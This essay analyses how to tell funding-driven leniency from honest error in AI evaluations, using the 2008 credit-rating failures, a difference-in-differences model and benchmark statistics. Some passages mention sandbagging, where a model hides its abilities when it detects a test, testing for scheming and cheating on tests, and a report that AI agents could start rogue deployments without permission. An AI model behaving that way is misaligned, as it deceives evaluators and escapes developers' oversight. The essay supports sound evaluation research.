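# Telling conflicts of interest from honest error in AI evaluation

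## How AI evaluators are paid, and two explanations for their errors

An AI evaluation is a test or structured judgement of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and what harm it could cause. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define it as the empirical assessment of a system's safety properties, capabilities and risks. Common methods are benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and risk assessments for a particular field, such as biology or computer security. Companies cite the results when they launch a model and when they argue that it is safe enough to release.

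Some AI evaluations contain errors that suit the company that built the system. There are two usual explanations. The evaluator may depend on the developer's money and, knowingly or not, skew its findings in the developer's favour. Or testing methods may be so immature that the evaluator would have made the same error without the money. An outsider who sees only the published result cannot easily tell which explanation is right. Economists faced the same problem after 2008, when the credit ratings of mortgage investments failed on a huge scale, and they looked for observable signs that would distinguish ratings biased by fees from honest mistakes. The rating agencies took their fees from the firms whose products they graded, as many AI evaluators do now.

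### Who evaluates AI systems

An evaluator is anyone who tests or judges an AI system and reports the result. That includes the developer, which usually knows the model best and has the most at stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that evaluate their own models as "grading their own homework" and points to the poor record of self-assessment in other industries.

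In a survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked OpenAI who tested its models before release. OpenAI's answers include a fair cross-section of outside evaluators. For o3, a reasoning model, OpenAI gave early versions to two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, which tested skills relevant to cyberattacks and biological weapons, among other things. METR, a nonprofit, measured how much the model could do on its own and whether it cheated on tests to get a high score. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested its hacking skills. Apollo Research looked for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people in charge of it. OpenAI also said it had sometimes paid private consultants.

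Benchmark builders such as the research institute Epoch AI write tests that other people often run. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of new tests: governments, governments working with contractors, outside groups funded by grants, and the AI companies. It also notes that developing a test and conducting it can be hard to separate. The distinction still matters when tracing funding, because an AI company with no influence over the person who runs a test may still have paid for the questions.

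Participants named on a joint evaluation report can have very different amounts of control over what it contains. When government institutes tested AI agents together in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any model.

Rivals also act as evaluators. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have tested each other's systems. A competitor has its own interest, which does not favour the company under test.

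Outside evaluators also do different kinds of work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes independent testing, review of the company's own methods, and sessions in which specialists try a model on problems from their field and then fill in a survey. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outside reviewers to criticize the method and results. Reviewers in that position work from the company's experiment, regardless of who pays them.

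### From wages to free access

A funding tie is anything of value that an evaluator gets from a developer. Employment is the strongest tie. Anthropic employees who assess its models receive a salary and may hold shares in the company, so a result that delays a product can directly cost them money.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or in credits for its models, and some turn it down. It says that no payment depends on the results. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market rate, because it wants evaluation to grow into an industry like older and larger ones. It refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. It also keeps any employee with a financial interest in a company from working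 on that company's evaluation.

Such rules prevent the crudest kind of influence, payment for a good result, but they can't remove the hope of another contract, which was the main concern of critics of the rating agencies. Evaluators commonly work with the same developer more than once. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months, after earlier joint projects on OpenAI's training methods. Working with a developer for a long time teaches an evaluator a great deal about the systems it tests, but it also gives the evaluator a business relationship it could lose.

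Developers also commission tests. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and has since reported its own models' scores on it.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether an organization is evaluating a developer or working for it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as groups that would work from inside the company. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the main audience for Goodfire's findings would be OpenAI's own researchers, and he thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. A possible sale is a financial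 interest that would not appear in a list of fees, although Goodfire, having declined, is not an obvious example of a company whose judgment is swayed by money.

METR has gone furthest in refusing money. Most of its funding comes from foundations and individual donors, with a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations made by employees of the leading ones or at their direction, though it was previously open to gifts from individual employees within limits. It does use large amounts of free tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of their models), for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Transluce, another nonprofit, accepts no payment for its six weeks inside OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but OpenAI covers the computing, devices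 and desks. METR and Transluce are unpaid evaluators in the sense that they take no money from the developer they evaluate, but they still have funding ties.

Access is the loosest tie and perhaps the hardest to do without. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine models that the public could not use. No outsider could have done the work without that access, and any of the four could decline next time. Adan and colleagues consider a philanthropic grant to be under the evaluator's control for as long as it runs, but a developer's credits only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. They draw on an argument by the researcher Meredith Whittaker that people who depend on industry's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when nobody censors them. The argument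 is plausible, but METR's report doesn't fit it easily. METR reached a conclusion no company would have asked for, that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which they run without their developers' permission. The report can't show whether METR would have written a harsher conclusion if its access had been guaranteed.

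### Leniency has two directions

Leniency is error in the direction the developer prefers, so an accurate result is not lenient even if it pleases the developer. The preferred direction depends on what the result is for. A company that sells a coding assistant wants a high score on a coding test because customers compare scores, so a score that is too high is lenient. When the same company argues that a model is safe to release, it wants a low estimate of the model's ability to break into computer networks, and an estimate that is too low is lenient.

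Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is an example of the low estimate. In it, the company argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and anything less capable. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. A developer would also be glad to advertise a model's ability to do technical research without much human help. If an evaluator underestimates that ability by giving the model poor instructions or too little computing time, the result weakens the developer's sales pitch but strengthens its safety argument.

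Models can cause errors of this kind on their own. OpenAI uses "sandbagging" to mean that a model deliberately underperforms or hides what it can do when it detects a test. During the evaluations of GPT-5, the company let several outside groups read the model's written reasoning, partly so that they could look for sandbagging. An evaluator that missed it would report too little danger, even if the evaluator had no financial interest in the result.

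### The credit ratings of 2008

A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of debts that a bank cuts into slices, called tranches, and sells to investors. When borrowers stop paying, the bottom tranche loses money first, and the top one loses money only after every tranche below it is wiped out. Rating agencies grade each tranche by its risk. The highest grade is AAA, written Aaa at Moody's, where it meant an expected five-year loss of less than 0.0016%, or $16 on a $1 million bond.

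These figures come from *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry. The commission had not approved the report. Until the 1970s, investors paid the agencies for their ratings. The industry then moved to issuer-pays, in which the seller of a bond chooses the agencies that rate it and pays their fees.

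Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's rated $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) built largely from mortgage debt and other loans, and it gave Aaa to 84% of them by value. House prices began to fall across the country in 2006. In July 2007 the rating agencies started to downgrade mortgage securities in bulk. By the end of 2008 Moody's had downgraded more than 90% of the Aaa tranches in CDOs issued in 2006, and about 80% of those tranches eventually failed to repay investors in full.

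### Bought opinions or a shared mistake

People who blame the fees start with the fact that the seller could choose which agency to hire. A bank that expected a harsh grade from one agency could go to another, and every agency knew it. From 2003 to 2004, Moody's share of the CDO ratings market fell from over 90% to between 60% and 70%, and by the autumn of 2005 it was back above 90%. The swing shows how much business an agency could lose and regain, but it proves nothing about standards, because the commission's staff gave no reason for it.

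The critics also point to timing. In October 2006 Moody's Economy.com, a sister company of the unit that rated these securities, forecast a crash in house prices in nearly 20 metropolitan areas and a probable national decline in 2007. Investors had turned pessimistic by February 2007, when an index of the cost of insuring lower-grade mortgage securities had lost about a third of its starting value. Moody's did not downgrade securities of that grade on a large scale until October 2007, and it kept rating billions of dollars of new mortgage securities Aaa even after the first mass downgrades. The critics argue that the bad news was available and the agencies had a reason to ignore it.

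The agencies' defenders answer that the agencies made a mistake nearly everyone made, which was to believe that mortgages in different places would not all go bad at once. An AAA grade on the top of a mortgage CDO depended on that belief. Suppose a CDO holds two bonds, each of which pays $1 or, with probability one-half, nothing, and issues a senior and a junior tranche of $1 each. If the bonds fail independently, the senior tranche loses its money only when both fail, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it is safer than either bond. If the bonds always fail together, the senior tranche fails half the time and is no safer than either bond.

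A national fall in house prices makes many mortgages default at once, and the United States had not seen one since the Great Depression. In the model that Moody's introduced in 2003 for some of the better-quality mortgages, simulated house prices rose by about 4% a year on average. The insurer AIG, which ran its own models, sold protection on the top tranches and later needed a government rescue. AIG earned money from that business, but unlike a rating agency, it also stood to lose its own money if the tranches failed. In April 2007 Moody's said publicly that it expected no material number of downgrades among subprime mortgage bonds rated A or higher. It would be strange for Moody's to publish that prediction if its analysts had known the ratings were false.

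Neither case is conclusive. A firm with fees to protect has reasons to reassure the public, so the April forecast fits the critics' account nearly as well as the defenders'. The October 2006 warning came after the agencies had graded much of the debt that later failed, so it counts against them much more for what they did in 2007 than for what they did in 2005.

People now have the same argument about AI evaluation. An evaluation is conflicted if it would have been less favourable without the funding tie, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. An honest error would have occurred even without the tie. If all evaluators make the same honest error because they use the same immature method, it is a common error, which is roughly what the agencies' defenders say happened with house prices.

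### Why the diagnosis changes the remedy

If fees cause the errors, the remedy is to change who pays the evaluator and who chooses it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also call for waiting periods when people move between industry and audit jobs, and for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. These measures would not have corrected the assumption about house prices. Even if investors had paid for every rating in 2005, an analyst who expected prices to keep rising would still have judged the top tranches very safe.

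Brundage and colleagues treat rigour as a separate requirement, which includes procedures that others can reproduce, criteria that companies cannot game, and auditors who set their own measures instead of checking the company's. Better methods also have limits, as the credit ratings show. At Moody's, the model produced a grade for each tranche, but a committee set the published rating and could depart from the model. With a sounder model, the committee would still have had that discretion and the same clients.

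A wrong diagnosis also leads to the wrong remedy. If most errors are honest, banning developers' fees would reduce the supply of evaluators and leave the errors in place. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which shows that a large evaluator can operate without those fees, but not that dozens could. If most errors instead come from the fees, evaluators who are given better tests will still have a reason to apply them leniently.

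A conflict of interest and an honest error can both affect the same result. Suppose a model would succeed at a dangerous task 50% of the time, but an evaluator with a funding tie reports 20%. Suppose also that without the tie, the same evaluator using the same method would have reported 30%. The estimate is then 30 points too low, 20 because of the method and 10 because of the tie. Nobody observes the 30% figure, so anyone trying to separate the two causes has to guess it from other evidence.

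A conflict of interest can also allow an honest error to persist. A rating agency that earns well from Aaa grades has little reason to look for the flaw in the assumption that produces them. Every analyst may believe the model, and the mistake may look innocent. But if somebody would have checked the assumption years earlier without the fees, the ratings were conflicted even though nobody lied.

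## What each explanation predicts

Nobody can observe what an evaluator would have reported without its funding tie, but an outsider can estimate the tie's effect by comparing results across several evaluators and several developers, which requires a simple model of what goes into a score.

### A model of a score

Sign every score so that higher is more favourable to the developer. A coding score can stay as it is, while an estimated danger of 20% becomes a safety score of 80. Then, for one evaluator, one developer and one test:

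score = truth + common error + habit + (b × funding tie) + noise

The truth is what a perfect measurement would give. Common error is the same for every evaluator on that test. Habit is the evaluator's own tendency to score high or low on that test, whoever built the model. The funding tie is 1 if the developer pays the evaluator and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the number of points the tie adds. Noise is luck in which questions the test contains and how the model answers them.

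In the earlier example of a dangerous task, the truth was 50, the method added 20 points and the tie added 10, so the evaluator reported a safety score of 80. If the conflict explanation is right, b is above zero, and if all the error is honest, b is zero. The other terms in the equation can be any size in either case.

People often take one-sided error as a mark of bias, but an honest mistake shared by many evaluators can also push all their results in the same direction. When Epoch AI ran open models through various hosting companies, some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests because of rate limits. Each fault makes a model look less capable than it is. If every evaluator of hacking skills had such faults, the field would understate the danger year after year, even if nobody took money. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang,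 2009) lists several honest explanations for the failed ratings, including unrealistic assumptions about house prices, fraud by mortgage lenders and coding errors. Most of these would have made ratings too high across the board.

A conflicted evaluation can also be too harsh. If common error takes 10 points off the score and the conflict of interest adds 4, the score is 6 points too low.

A simulation can't settle the value of b either, because its designers have to build in any conflict of interest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation with a setting that makes the evaluator a company whose revenue depends on the providers it tests. Such a simulation can show what would follow from that conflict.

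### The double comparison

Suppose developer X pays evaluator A and developer Y does not. Evaluator B takes money from neither. Both evaluators run the same test on both developers' models.

| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 72 | 65 |
| Evaluator B | 66 | 63 |
| A minus B | 6 | 2 |

A puts X seven points above Y, but X's model may simply be better. A also scores X six points higher than B does, but A may be generous to everyone. A's score for Y, which pays A nothing, shows how generous A ordinarily is: two points more than B. Subtracting that ordinary generosity gives the estimate of b:

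(72 − 66) − (65 − 63) = 4 points

Both scores for X include the truth about X and the common error, so these cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The same happens for Y. The difference between A's and B's habits appears in both brackets, so it cancels too, leaving only b and noise. Economists call this method a difference in differences.

Research on AI judges has needed the same correction. An AI judge is a language model that grades models' answers, and it may give its own answers higher marks than they deserve. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) identifies two mistakes in earlier work. Some researchers compared a judge's marks for its own answers with its marks for other models' answers, so they could mistake better answers for bias. Others compared a judge's marks for its own answers with human marks, so they could mistake general leniency for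 bias. The paper's method uses human ratings to measure quality and adjusts for each judge's general leniency. After these adjustments, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

Correcting for answer quality can change which judges look biased. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another's answers 9,312 times. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi looked unbiased. But that measure had a 0.95 correlation with the quality of the families' answers. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, every family did better with a judge from its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The gain was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi.

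Those judges showed this effect with no money at stake, so a positive result does not prove a conflict of interest. Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity, since the same-family coefficient fell by 61% once the regression accounted for how predictable each judge found the text. The double comparison detects that A treats X specially. The reason could be X's money, or it could be that X hired A because A already understood X's kind of system.

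Evaluator B may also be biased. Even though it is unpaid, it might soften its report on X if it depends on X for access, and the estimate would then be smaller than b. If B depends equally on X and Y, the softening in the two reports cancels out.

### How many questions it takes

The estimate of 4 points could easily be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model answers a share s of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n). The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an endless supply of such questions. X's score of 72% from evaluator A on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28/200), or 3.2 points, and the other three scores have similar standard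 errors.

The double comparison inherits the noise in all four scores. Variances add even when the scores themselves are subtracted, so its standard error is

√((0.2016 + 0.2275 + 0.2244 + 0.2331)/200) = √(0.8866/200) = 0.0666, or 6.66 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −9 to +17. The data are consistent with an evaluator that is badly biased towards X, biased against it, or unbiased.

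Reducing the standard error to 2 points requires 0.8866/0.02², or about 2,217, questions per score. An estimate of 4 would then just clear the usual threshold for significance, but if b really were 4, about half of all such studies would fall below that threshold by chance. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size requires about 4,350 questions per score, according to Miller's formula for planning a test.

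Few tests are that long. GPQA-Diamond, a popular multiple-choice test of hard science, has 198 questions. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on it with various prompts and settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The 6.66 figure assumes that each of the four scores comes from a fresh set of questions. The estimate is much more precise if both evaluators give both models the same questions, because a hard question lowers all four scores and its difficulty largely cancels out of the double difference. The analyst calculates the double difference for each question, then takes the standard error of the average.

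The gain depends on where the noise comes from. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Pairing reduces data noise, and averaging several runs reduces prediction noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance per answer is then 1/12 from differences in difficulty and 1/6 from variation between runs. With 200 questions, the double comparison starts with a standard error of 7.1 points. In the best case, where pairing removes all the variance from difficulty, the error falls to 5.8. If each evaluator also runs every question ten times and averages the answers, it falls to 1.8, a level that would otherwise require more than 2,000 questions.

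Real tests show similar gains. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing cuts that to 8, and pairing with averaging cuts it to between 2 and 4. Analysts need the results for each question to do this, and Wang urges the people who run leaderboards to publish them.

### Errors that more questions don't remove

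The double comparison assumes that A's habit affects X and Y equally. That assumption can fail because of the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and computing budget an evaluator uses to run a model. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, the harness made by its developer, Anthropic. If A ran every company's model in Claude Code and B ran every model in the standard harness, each evaluator would be consistent. But if the other company's model gained nothing from Claude Code, the double comparison would make A appear to favour Anthropic by 9.5 points, whoever pays A.

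A could have a good reason for its choice. Epoch AI thinks a standard harness is usually enough to compare models, but that evaluators need leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best models can do.

It is unclear how often this happens. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) found that the choice of harness made little difference for seven of its nine models, whose scores varied by at most 2.3 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also found no harness ahead on average, but some models did better in one harness and others in another. That pattern is a problem for the double comparison because averages hide it.

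*Harness-Bench* (2026) ran something close to a double comparison on a larger scale, with ten models in seven harnesses. It calculated how far each pairing's score differed from the score predicted by the model's average and the harness's average. Kimi-K3 scored about 7 points lower than predicted in Claude Code, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.6 points higher than predicted in a harness called Goose. Dropping one other model from the comparison cut the second figure to 1.9. An estimate of 4 points for b is well within the range that harnesses alone can produce.

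Adding more questions doesn't fix this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between harnesses on model rankings ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 is full agreement, though the low figure is very uncertain. AI judges can cause similar problems. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in one set of safety ratings to the choice of judge, and finds that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. A judge's severity cancels out of the double comparison if it applies equally to everyone, but not if it applies only to one developer's style of answer. In that case, a longer test only measures the severity more precisely.

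A better defence is to compare many pairs of evaluators and developers, some with funding ties and some without. One unusual harness can make the results from a single pair look like a conflict of interest, but harness quirks would be unlikely to match the funding ties across thirty pairs.

### Vague methods give conflict room to act

So far b has been a fixed number, but a funding tie can move a result only as far as the method allows. An evaluator has far more decisions to make when judging whether a model gave "meaningful help" to somebody planning an attack than when working with a fixed prompt, a fixed harness and an answer key.

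Let b = k × v be the number of points the tie adds, where v is the vagueness of the method, from 0 (every step fixed in advance) to 1 (everything left to judgment), and k is the number of points the tie would add if v were 1. If k is 8 and v is 0.5, the tie adds 4 points. Fixing every step in advance would remove those 4 points even if the developer still paid, and so would removing the tie, even if the method stayed vague.

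Those 4 points required both conflict and immaturity, so they can't be divided between the two causes. It still makes sense to ask which cause produced the rest of the error. Common error and habit are honest, and they would remain under a ban on developers' fees. The 4 points still count as conflicted, but a regulator could remove them by addressing either cause and can choose the cheaper option.

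Assuming a straight-line relation between b and v may be too optimistic. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in a 2002 article on auditing, as summarized on the Management And Accounting Web, that very little ambiguity is enough to produce biased judgments, so stricter accounting standards were unlikely to help much. If they are right, b rises steeply with the first bit of vagueness and then levels off. Halving a method's vagueness might then leave most of the bias in place.

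AI evaluation leaves evaluators a lot of room for choice. Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond, one of the simplest tests, and found that they used different instructions and different default settings for how random the model's answers should be. On a coding benchmark, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Messing cites a study of research that uses language models to label data, which found that someone determined to mislead could reverse 68% of the statistically significant effects by choosing a suitable model and prompt. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation methods as still maturing and says that the leading AI companies largely decide who tests their models and who pays. AI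 evaluation therefore currently has both vague methods and ties between evaluators and the companies whose models they test.

Vagueness also increases honest error, so either explanation would fit a finding that evaluators are most lenient where methods are vaguest. The conflict explanation more specifically predicts that the gap in leniency between paid and unpaid evaluators widens as the method gets vaguer.

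### Bias that nobody notices

Griffin and Tang say a central question about the rating agencies is whether they knowingly inflated their ratings or truthfully gave their best assessment. The fee could also shift an analyst's best assessment without the analyst knowing, and the analyst would still report it truthfully.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that among the accountants who audit companies, deliberate corruption was probably the exception and unconscious bias far more common. The psychological research they drew on shows that people notice evidence for the conclusion they want and give unwelcome evidence extra scrutiny. The same could happen in an AI evaluation. Suppose a client's score is disappointing, so the evaluator looks for a fault, finds that the hosting company cut some answers short, and rightly runs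 the test again. If nobody checks whether the model had seen the questions before when a score is pleasing, the results will lean towards the client even though every correction the evaluator makes is right.

They describe two other ways in which bias can build up. People endorse someone else's slanted proposal more readily than they make one of their own, which is a reason to worry about outside reviewers who only check a company's own experiment. Small concessions can also grow. An auditor who lets a doubtful practice pass one year may accept a worse one the next, partly to avoid admitting the earlier mistake.

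*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested part of this on 139 professional auditors. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The difference was narrowly statistically significant. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but that difference could have been chance. The experiment may well understate the effect of a real client, because the client was imaginary and the auditors' consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

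In another experiment, 56 people acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company that experts valued at $14 million. The agents also gave a private valuation, which their clients never saw, and earned extra money if it came close to the experts' figure. Sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but it was $4.2 million below the experts', so they seem to have believed most of what they said.

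Agents' private valuations did not differ significantly whether they were paid a fixed fee, paid a share of the outcome or motivated by the hope of future business. This is weak evidence that the form of payment doesn't matter, since the payments were a few dollars and each form was tested on only about 19 agents, split between buyers and sellers. But if the effect comes mainly from working for somebody, b could be well above zero without rising as the fee rises, and an evaluator might be biased even if its leniency doesn't vary with the size of its contracts.

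Unconscious bias leaves no incriminating documents. Griffin and Tang mention that US regulators reviewed more than two million emails from the rating agencies and found only a few embarrassing ones, and that the president of Standard & Poor's told Congress there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts. Analysts who sincerely believed inflated ratings would have left much the same emails as analysts who made honest mistakes. The emails are therefore good evidence against a conspiracy, but not much evidence about b. The theory can still be tested, because b measures the effect on the scores, not anyone's intentions.

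Nelson, an accounting researcher who criticized the theory, wanted more data before any reform of auditing. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Both sides could be right, because it can make sense to act on a likely conflict before anyone has measured it. But the experiments involved accountants and hired volunteers, so applying their results to people who test AI systems is an extrapolation.

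### Four signs

Economists studied the failed credit ratings with four kinds of evidence, and each has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Sign | If funding ties cause leniency | If the error is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with unpaid evaluators | Paid evaluators favour the developers that pay them, even after allowing for how they score everyone else | Any gap between paid and unpaid evaluators is the same for developers that pay and developers that don't |
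| Departures from the stated method | Departures mostly help the developer that pays, and make the results less accurate | Departures help and hurt developers alike, or lean one way regardless of who pays |
| Leniency that follows money | Developers that bring an evaluator more business get more lenient results | Leniency has no relation to the amount of business once the analyst allows for how hard each system is to judge |
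| New and established kinds of product | The gap between paid and unpaid evaluators is widest on new kinds | All evaluators make larger errors on new kinds, and the errors shrink with experience |

The predictions are tendencies, and other causes can produce the same patterns. For example, if a developer commissions several evaluations and publishes only the best one, its paid evaluators can look lenient even if all of them were scrupulous.

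### How the signs combine

How much a sign should change someone's mind depends on how probable it would be if b were above zero, compared with how probable it would be if b were zero. Multiplying the prior odds of a conflict by the ratio of the first probability to the second gives the updated odds.

In the double comparison, with 200 questions per score and no pairing, an estimate of 4 points is only 1.2 times as probable if b is 4 as it is if b is zero. Someone who thought the two values equally likely should therefore raise their probability that b is 4 from 50% to about 55%. With 2,217 questions per score, the same estimate is 7.4 times as probable, and the 50% becomes 88%. These figures assume that only noise makes the estimate differ from b, so they ignore the harness problem.

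The other signs need rougher guesses, so the numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose a large, well-run comparison has a 60% chance of finding that paid evaluators favour their clients if there is a conflict of interest, and a 20% chance if there isn't. That finding multiplies the odds of a conflict by 3, and its absence halves them (0.4/0.8). Suppose also that departures from the stated method in the client's favour turn up 50% of the time with a conflict and 25% without, a ratio of 2. If the signs are independent, someone who starts at even odds and sees both reaches 6 to 1, or 86%. If the remaining two signs are also present, with ratios of 2 and 1.5, the odds reach 18 to 1, or 95%.

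But the signs often aren't independent. Suppose A abandoned its published harness and ran X's model in X's own, which raised X's score. The departure from the stated method and the gap between A and B are then the same event, counted twice. Someone who already knows about the gap might expect to find a departure 80% of the time whether or not there is a conflict, so finding one multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them at 3 to 1, or 75%. The right multiplier is the ratio for the new sign given the signs already seen. If X is also A's largest client and the test is of a new kind, that one choice of harness can produce all four signs, and multiplying their ratios as though they were independent would raise the probability from 75% to 95%.

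## Comparing paid and unpaid evaluators

Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970. Investors paid for Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings until July 1974, when S&P also began charging the companies that issued the bonds. In the years between, the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different groups. Economists have used S&P's switch to measure how the fees affected ratings.

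### The switch of 1974

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used a version of the double comparison, with the periods before and after S&P switched to charging issuers in place of the two developers. They studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, using Moody's rating of each bond as the benchmark. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, then rose after the switch until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. Better company finances or looser standards across the industry should have raised Moody's ratings too, so neither can explain why S&P caught up.

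The average rise was about 20% of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered an issuer's interest rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, such as those of lower credit quality. If S&P had decided that its old standards were too strict, it would have had no obvious reason to relax them for those bonds alone.

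Issuer-paid agencies may instead have given higher ratings because they were better informed, since a company may show the agency it hires internal figures that investors never see. Bonsall (2014) argues for this explanation in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, also using a difference-in-differences design. More optimistic ratings from the issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later. After the agencies adopted issuer-pays, their default predictions also became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that investors still paid.

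Both studies are consistent with b being above zero in the 1970s. They differ on whether payment made the ratings less accurate or more accurate. The pattern across bonds doesn't settle this, because a higher fee can pay for more analysis, and private information is most useful when a company's prospects are doubtful. Both studies could be partly right, since an agency can get better at telling which companies will default and still rate all its clients slightly too high.

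The same ambiguity applies to AI. A developer that pays an evaluator may also give it documentation, help from engineers and access to the model's hidden reasoning. If the evaluator then gets a higher coding score than an outsider did, the outsider's score may be the wrong one. Bond researchers can check ratings against later defaults, but AI evaluators rarely get such a clear answer, especially about dangerous abilities that nobody wants to see used.

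### S&P against an agency that investors pay

Investors who subscribe to Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency, pay for its ratings. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared its ratings with S&P's in a 2012 paper, whose abstract appears in Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*. S&P was more likely to rate a company higher than Egan-Jones did if the company had a lot of short-term debt, had a new chief executive or finance chief, or had taken few of its past bonds to S&P. Strobl and Xia consider S&P's conflict of interest most severe in these cases. For example, a company with short-term debt has to borrow again soon, so it may have more bonds to rate.

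They found no sign that the same characteristics affected the interest rates investors demanded, and suggested that investors may not have known about the inflated ratings. The ratings also may not have been inflated, in which case investors had nothing to correct.

Egan-Jones has an obvious interest in its list of studies, all of which are favourable to it. Several concern speed. Valentina Bruno, Kimberly Cornaggia and Jess Cornaggia found that an investor-paid agency's ratings were more timely than those of a traditional, issuer-paid agency. The difference existed before and after US regulators gave the investor-paid agency official status in 2007, so they attribute it to the source of payment rather than the status. But a slow agency isn't necessarily lenient, because its ratings will be too high for declining companies and too low for recovering ones.

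A more recent comparison is less favorable to investor-paid ratings. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three issuer-paid agencies. Of these, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and had similar or lower accuracy. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often, which spared investors some sudden large downgrades, but it also reversed itself more often. Qin and Zhou conclude that neither way of paying produces stricter or more accurate ratings.

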